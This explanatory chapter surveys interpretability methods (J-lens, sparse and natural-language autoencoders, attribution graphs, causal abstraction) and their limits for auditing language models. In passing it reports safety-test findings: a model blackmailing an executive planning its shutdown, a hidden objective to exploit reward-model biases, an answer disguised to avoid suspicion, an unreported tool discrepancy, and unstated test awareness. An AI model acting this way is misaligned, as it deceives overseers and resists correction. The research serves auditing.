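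Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens concepts at each token, except for words the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice and sentiment tests barely changed. The researchers compare these concepts to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a small set of information that many brain processes can use. The concepts account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so the J-lens covers only a small part of the model's internal state, but that part is important for reasoning.

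### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, which requires tracking line length, but numbers appear in the readout only when the prompt asks about the length. The readouts are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic form of the J-lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

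A word can also appear in the readout without affecting how the model does the task. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranks near the top of the readout whatever the task. If the prompt asks for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changes the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But if the prompt asks the model to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish after the same replacement, so it must be using some other representation of the language for that.

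Probes have a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unstated middle steps and split each probe's direction into a part that the J-lens could express, typically 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Replacing the J-lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Replacing the rest did so on 28%, but on only 6% when they held the J-lens part fixed. Most of each probe's direction therefore had little effect of its own on the answers.

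Even when a word matters, someone has to work out what it refers to. The word "fake" appeared in readouts from several of Anthropic's safety tests. In one, a model invented a software bug and presented it as a discovery, and "fake" apparently referred to its own fabrication. In another, it referred to search results that a tester had made up. In a third, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and "fake" referred to the whole scenario. An inspector who saw only the readout couldn't tell whether the model was deceiving someone or had noticed a deception.

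With "fake", "fictional" and related words removed from its activations, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. Recognizing the test was therefore one reason the model had behaved well, though it still declined to blackmail in most runs.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, have known biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The model had learned to exploit these biases and hide this. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens readout even for prompts like "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the J-lens readout for a normal model, and neither word appeared in the logit lens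 readout for the model with the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to count because they knew about the hidden objective, and an auditor who didn't might overlook two words in a list of 25.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to find recurring patterns in activations. It converts h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Each number in z is called a latent. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, each latent might correspond to one of those features.

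The encoder produces z, and the decoder produces ĥ, the rebuilt version of h:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts both sets of weights and biases to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error, added up over all the numbers in h. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The decoder's directions usually have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by making z small and the decoder weights large.)

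Reducing one term can increase the other. Suppose h lies exactly along one latent's direction with a strength of 1, and λ is 0.1. Setting the latent to 1 reconstructs h perfectly, so the total is just the penalty of 0.1. Setting it to 0.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. Training therefore favors 0.95, even though it understates the feature's strength.

The penalty can also favour the wrong features. In the pentagon model, which stores five features in two numbers, features 1 and 3 together produce the same two numbers as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature could rebuild these numbers perfectly using either latents 1 and 3 or latent 2 alone. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for latents 1 and 3 and 0.062 for latent 2, so the loss is lower with latent 2 even when features 1 and 3 are the ones present.

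Many newer autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token. A typical design has 64 latents for each number in h and a k of 32. For Qwen3-32B, this design would have 327,680 latents per layer, with 32 active at a time.

The latents have no names at first, so a researcher or a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description, such as "mentions of France". Researchers check these descriptions with prediction tests, as they do for neurons.

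### The same scores for networks that had learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these checks would give lower scores for a network that had learned nothing. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

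Researchers trained autoencoders on trained and random versions of models of different sizes, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. A model then read the descriptions and judged whether highlighted words in a passage were ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of both about equally well. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower.

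A random network still starts with the same list of numbers every time the word "France" appears, and some trace of that list survives through the layers. A latent can pick up this trace, which makes "the word France" a correct and easily tested description of the latent. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance.

Entropy, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent, did separate trained networks from random ones. It is 0 bits if a latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as would be expected if the latents there represented more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks.

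The result casts more doubt on the scores than on autoencoders. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and they mention earlier work in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. But a high average score could come entirely from latents that detect single words, such as "France", which can be found without an autoencoder.

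### Are autoencoders useful in practice?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, for example, and the team made its research on autoencoders a lower priority. Defenders replied that probes naturally do better when researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples. An autoencoder could still help researchers find things nobody had thought to label.

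The model with the hidden objective is a good test of this reply, because an auditor starts without knowing the objective. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors a sparse autoencoder trained on general text, but it didn't reliably help them. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. In earlier experiments, auditors had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the documents that had given the model its objective. Autoencoders may therefore find unlabelled concepts mainly when those concepts are common in their training text, a serious limitation for an auditor looking for something rare.

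Anthropic still uses autoencoders alongside other tools. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to look at certain database records but came across the answer to its task by accident. It submitted the answer with a margin of error chosen to look "tight but not implausibly tight". While it wrote this, latents related to avoiding suspicion were active. No worrying latents had been active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the exposure was accidental. The absence of worrying latents is weaker evidence than their presence, because an autoencoder may have no latent for the relevant thought.

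### Autoencoders that write English

A natural language autoencoder also compresses h and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation. The prompt includes a placeholder token whose numbers the software replaces with h. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and must reproduce h from it.

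The reconstructor learns by gradient descent to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², just as in a sparse autoencoder. This doesn't work directly for the verbalizer, because it chooses one word or another, with no small steps in between for calculus to follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. In their version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns

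reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Another leads it to (1, 0), with an error of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. The rewards are −0.08 and −0.80, so training makes descriptions like the first one more likely. (In practice, the researchers also adjust the reward and add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.)

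The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers wrote garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. To avoid this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. After this step, the reconstructor recovers about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%.

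The models could also have developed a hidden code inside normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Results from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The method's descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that someone had translated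 into English while leaving the answers in the original language. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the faulty data existed independently of the tool.

In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph, which estimates how features affect an output, supported this. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

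The largest set of results concerns evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states indicated it knew it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a destructive coding test, though it never wrote that it knew. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

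These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as aware if a grader flagged even one description. If one description in a thousand caused a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware for that reason alone. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The tool had probably detected the topic of those conversations rather than a belief, and the same error is possible with the probe.

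The comparisons between conditions are more convincing than the percentages. Measured awareness fell, or at least didn't rise, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the score was lower than how often the model openly wrote that it was in a test.

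Later models show similar signs. Claude Mythos Preview showed evaluation awareness, most of it unstated, in 7.6% of turns in automated audits, compared with about 0.3% of turns in Anthropic's internal coding sessions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) also reports significant rates of awareness that the model doesn't always state.

### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave natural language autoencoders to AI auditors investigating the model with the hidden objective. An auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with only other tools.

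That is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of runs. The tool helped them connect the model's odd habits to a common cause but didn't help them find significantly more of those habits. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. When auditors could search the text from the model's first stage of training, they often found the incriminating documents almost immediately, without looking inside the model.

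The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights also contained the secret. When it wrote about reward-model bias, the idea could have come from the activation or from those weights. An auditor may not care, because the misaligned model contains the secret either way, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what that model was computing at that particular token.

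### Why fluent text can still be wrong

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain made-up details. When Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, the description correctly mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used in its rhyme. But the description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the text didn't mention.

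Such errors can survive because the reward depends on how closely the reconstructor reproduces the original numbers. A description that names the wrong Korean source may still lead it to roughly the right numbers, because the source is about the right subject. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, so accuracy has some effect on the reward. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

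Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. They could check this by comparing the claims with the original text. There is no equivalent text for checking a claim like "the model suspects a test", and the same patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

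The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Probes need only one multiplication for each number in h, so they are much more practical for monitoring a model continuously.

| Tool | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
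| Linear probe | Whether an activation contains information about a property that people have labelled | Whether the model uses that information, or anything that nobody thought to label |
| J-lens | Which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later | What those words refer to, or processing that doesn't use such words |
| Sparse autoencoder | Recurring patterns in activations, including ones that nobody had labelled | Whether a pattern reflects something the model learned, or concepts too rare in the autoencoder's training text |
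| Natural language autoencoder | A readable hypothesis about what an activation represents | Whether a particular sentence in the description is true, or which algorithm the model is running |

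## How an explanation of a network is tested

A readable description of an activation is a hypothesis about what the model is computing. Researchers test it by deliberately changing the activation, which is called an intervention, and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In one example, they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

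### Why a correlation is not enough

An activation can carry information that the model never uses, as the probe for French text showed. A direction that is active whenever a text mentions France could also track a topic that often comes up alongside it, such as Europe.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. For example, if the state for France became active by mistake during a question about Belgium, and the model answered "Paris", the state would have misrepresented the question and would help explain the error. A correlation between a state and what it is thought to represent is evidence only for the first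 condition.

### Three ways to intervene

The small network with neurons A and B can show how interventions work. Its score for "Paris" is the first number the layer outputs plus half the second. Without intervention, the score is 3.50 for the token (3, 1) and 2.75 for (1, 2).

Ablation means switching off part of a network. The researcher runs the network normally, runs it again on the same input with the part's activation set to 0, and compares the outputs. For the token (1, 2), ablating B removes its contribution of (0.3, 0.9), and the score falls from 2.75 to 2.00. Ablating A removes (0.5, −1), but the score stays at 2.75 because the effects of those two numbers on the score cancel out. Neuron A is strongly active on both tokens but doesn't affect the score for "Paris" on either.

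If ablating a part doesn't change the network's output, that doesn't prove the part is unused, since another part may do the same job. Ablating a part by setting it to 0 can also put the network in an unusual state if the part is rarely 0.

Activation patching, which is also called an interchange intervention, uses a value that the part really takes on another input:

1. Run the network on one input, here (1, 2), and save B's activation of 3.
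2. Run it on a second input, here (3, 1), where B's activation is normally 0.
3. Replace the 0 with the saved 3 and let the network finish.
4. Compare the result with the normal output for the second input.

The score rises from 3.50 to 4.25, so B's state from the first input makes "Paris" more likely on the second. The saved value is realistic, but no ordinary run of this network would combine an activation of 3 for B with the token (3, 1).

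Steering means strengthening, weakening or reversing a part, or adding a chosen direction to the residual stream. Doubling B's activation for (1, 2) raises the score from 2.75 to 3.50, and reversing it to −3 lowers the score to 1.25. Without steering, B can never reach −3, because the layer turns negative sums into zero. Strong steering can therefore show that a part can affect the output, but not how much it normally does.

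### Attribution graphs

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so researchers need a way to choose where to intervene. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first draw a map, called an attribution graph, of how a model arrived at one particular token. They then use interventions to test parts of the map.

Ameisen and colleagues start by building a replacement model, which uses features in place of the original model's neurons. To get these features, they train a second network to imitate the original model's feed-forward steps. Each feature is rarely active, much like a latent in a sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for a typical token.

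The imitation is far from perfect. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50% of test prompts. (These were somewhat hard prompts, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at each layer for the replacement model's errors. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the corrections force it to, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

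The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the likely output tokens. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the weight that connects them. If the activation is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the arrow has a strength of 1. Because everything else is fixed, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, arrows with strengths of 1, 0.4 and −0.2 give a total input of 1.2.

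Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. By default it cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers group similar features by hand, which leaves some room for judgement about what the graph shows.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". According to the graph, some features work out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Features for the rough sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This method differs from both algorithms suggested earlier for a cash register.

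Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit path weakened and the path for the size stayed mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98 with high confidence.

The experiment is good evidence for two largely separate paths, but it doesn't show why the answer ended in 8. With the 6 gone, perhaps the model added 9 to itself, which gives 18. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the researchers reverse the features for the final 9, since 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

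They also compared, for many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of how much one influences the other with the effect of ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the pairs in the right order. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original and the corrected replacement point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grow considerably over later layers.

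Some distortions come from the method's design. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", in a version of the method with separate features for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. The standard version merges these repeated steps into one early step. This makes the graph easier to read, but inaccurate if the original model does contain the longer chain.

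The graphs also do not show why an attention head attends to one token rather than another, because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of the features involved.

A bigger limitation is that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party collection of notes on Anthropic's papers. The published examples are therefore probably among the clearest, and the model's computation on other prompts may not be as tidy as its addition.

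### What a replication found

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, with the caveat that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test of the method on GPT-2 Small. Goodfire's researchers wrote most of the code themselves and chose a task whose mechanism others had already explained.

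The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in GPT-2 Small work together on such prompts to suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

Goodfire also found features that promote later years, but its overall results were messier. The feature with the strongest link to the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of when the war began, so it would favour 1762 even for a war that started in 1790. Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, as if the model had stored that case separately. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

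Another feature promotes even years after odd ones. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". The researchers suggest that it represents opposition in general, but they didn't test this by intervening.

Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant, interpretable features with much less manual work than the 2023 study needed, though the result is less clean. The messiness could come from the model or from the method. Goodfire selected all the features using a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the odd ones. Without interventions, the replication can't show whether its description or the 2023 study's is closer to what GPT-2 Small does.

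### Testing an algorithm on a network that adds

Researchers use attribution graphs to look for an algorithm in a network. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm first and then test whether the network follows it.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher thinks a certain internal state holds S, and tests this with activation patching:

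1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, S is 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). Now S should be 9, and the output is 15.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the state for S with the one from the second run.

The hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use that state, the output will still be 6. If the state holds the sum of all three numbers, the output will be 15.

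An output of 12 does not prove that the state held a + b. If the state held b + c instead, the network would add 1 to 11 and also get 12. If it held a + c, the network would add 2 to 10 and get the same result. All three hypotheses predict 12 because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. If the second input were (4, 7, 5), the predicted output would be 14 for a + b, 13 for b + c, and 11 for a + c.

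| What the patched state holds | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (4, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, including ones on which the plausible rivals disagree.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between their states under which interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues write this as

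τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network (the low level), H is the algorithm (the high level), and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the intervention. In the example, i replaces one internal state with another, and ω(i) sets S to 9. The equation holds if changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the translated change in the algorithm. It has to hold for every intervention the mapping covers.

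### Finding the state to patch

The state for S may not be in any single neuron. Suppose two neurons hold S and c in rotated form, using the same rotation as in the earlier example:

- first neuron = 0.6S − 0.8c
- second neuron = 0.8S + 0.6c

The activations are (−0.6, 4.2) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (0.6, 10.8) for (4, 5, 6). The network outputs −0.2 times the first activation plus 1.4 times the second, which correctly gives 6 and 15.

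Patching the first neuron alone gives 5.76, and patching the second alone gives 15.24. A researcher who tried only single neurons would wrongly reject the hypothesis. But undoing the rotation turns the activations into (3, 3) and (9, 6), the values of S and c in the two runs. Replacing S in the first run with S from the second gives (9, 3). Reapplying the rotation gives activations of (3, 9), and the output is −0.2 × 3 + 1.4 × 9 = 12.

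In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new patches for which the outputs match the predictions.

Geiger and colleagues describe a successful use of this method. The network received two pairs of objects and had to classify whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier researchers couldn't find this algorithm in groups of individual neurons, but it could be found after a rotation.

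### How much freedom should the mapping have?

The test is easier to pass when the mapping has more freedom. Suppose another network has one neuron that computes a + b and a second that computes a + b + c directly from the inputs. On the input (1, 2, 3), their activations are 3 and 6. The output copies the second neuron, so patching the first doesn't change the output.

The test succeeds under a different mapping, in which S is the first neuron and c is the second neuron minus the first. Patching S with 9 while keeping c at 3 sets the first neuron to 9 and the second to 12. The output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts, and the test succeeds for every pair of inputs. But this works because the patch also changes the second neuron, and the network never uses its own a + b to get the answer. No rotation passes the test on all inputs, so whether the network "computes a + b first" depends on which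 mappings the researcher allows.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same structure and acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really carry out the two-step algorithm.

Philosophers had a similar problem with physical objects in general. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used it against simple theories of what it takes to carry out a computation. The argument goes roughly like this:

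1. An object carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that they occur in the right order.
2. Almost any object passes through many different states, and there are no limits on the mapping.
3. Therefore almost any object carries out almost any computation.

For example, a rock in the sun warms from 20.1 to 20.2 and then 20.3 degrees. Someone could label these states "inputs 1, 2 and 3", "S = 3" and "output 6", and claim that the rock has added the numbers. Few people accept this, so the condition in the first premise must be too weak.

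David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock really added numbers, we could give it 4, 5 and 6, and it would pass through the state for S = 9 and end in the state for 15. The labels don't cover this case. Chalmers also required the separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object, with matching causal relations between them.

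Patching seems to meet Chalmers's demand, because it directly checks what the network would do if S were 9.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that counterfactuals are not enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
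- Different inputs always lead to different internal states, at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one internal state that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use states produced by actual inputs. A network that computes b + c first would therefore also pass a test for computing a + b first.

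The second and third assumptions roughly explain why. Since every input leaves a unique state, a complicated enough mapping can identify both inputs from their states, compute the algorithm's answer, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only outputs the result. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

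The assumptions are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights if its numbers have unlimited precision, though real computers round them. The third fails for designs that make certain tokens impossible to produce, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings in practice. One task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an internal variable that records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and it outputs the other name.

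They tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small reversible neural network as the mapping. It scored 100% even on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. A model can therefore get a perfect score without following any useful algorithm.

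In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training and came close to perfect only at the end, while the most complex mapping scored nearly perfectly from the first step. A high score with a rotation therefore depends much more on what the model has learned than a high score with the most complex mapping does. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may learn some of the task themselves.

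This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. A researcher who allows only rotations assumes that the network stores features as directions, and may miss anything stored in another way. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store a symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the numbers along that direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but that may partly reflect where researchers have looked. Allowing every mapping avoids the assumption, but then every network passes the test.

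### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that, with no limits on the mapping, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping would let someone control the output. But they say such a claim can be true without explaining anything. People usually want an explanation to help predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and most of these mappings would not help with that.

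Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike when the pictures are shapes and faces. One explanation is that she compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results. If so, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the explanation was too general, even though it fitted everything she had done before.

Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. The score was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared while the mapping was learned. In contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would get new versions of a task right, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

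The complex mappings did generalise in part, working on new combinations of inputs but not on new names. A researcher who held back some sentences for testing, as is standard, would have seen a perfect score and no sign that the mappings failed on new names.

Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the mappings were to find, writing that even reversible neural networks couldn't learn them. The networks scored about 50% for one algorithm, which copies its first input, but nearly 100% for others. The danger is therefore practical as well as theoretical. Their reply doesn't settle which mappings to allow. They expect that to depend on the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

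### When two explanations are the same

Another approach, taken by Sun and Toneva, is to ask whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. They regard two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every network, so researchers use an approximation. For each of two models, they make variants by changing parts that don't affect how the model does the task. They then check whether a model's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The variant should be closer about half the time if the two models use the same algorithm, and nearly always if they use different ones.

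The score, called congruity, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For example, if the variant is closer in 16 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.4.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect that two algorithms are related without being identical.

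They also used sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that shares its algorithm.

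The method still faces the dilemma about mappings, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one model's states into the other's. Researchers also need to know which parts of the model matter for the task before they can make the variants, and they can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

### What a passed test supports

Suppose a rotation finds a state for S in the adding network, and the patched outputs match the hypothesis on 98% of 10,000 new pairs of inputs, including many on which rival hypotheses disagree. This is strong evidence that the state serves as a + b on inputs like these. It doesn't show that the network handles negative numbers in the same way, or that a + b is the only correct description, since one network can fit several algorithms, especially at different levels of detail.

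The score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the same kind of mapping reaches 98% on an untrained copy of the network, the result is almost no evidence of what the trained one learned. A score of only 20% on the untrained copy would make the result much more convincing. It also matters how many hypotheses and prompts the researchers tried before they found one that worked.

By these standards, the experiment that replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude is encouraging but incomplete evidence that the model represents the country and uses that representation to look up facts. Across all the kinds of question tested, such replacements failed in most trials at normal strength, so either the method often misses the relevant state or the model often also uses something else.

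An explanation of deception would be even harder to test than an explanation of addition. Everyone agrees on what a + b is, so a hypothesis about addition makes an exact prediction. A researcher who claims that a state represents an intention to deceive first has to say what the model would do differently without it. If removing the state makes the model honest, the state affects honesty. But removing a state that represents uncertainty, or the topic of the conversation, might have the same effect, so the researcher would need to test inputs on which these explanations predict different answers.

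## What can be learned from a model's text alone

Interventions require access to the numbers inside a model. Most users have only black-box access, meaning they can send text and see what comes back.

A typical commercial interface returns an answer, and some interfaces for programmers also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step. If the model writes a chain of thought, the user may see all of it, a summary or nothing. Even safety testers don't always get the full text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two of the three days it spent testing the model. It had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

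The weights and activations stay on the company's servers, usually along with any instructions the company adds before the user's message. The answer may not come from the model the user chose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when safety classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic serves a response from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

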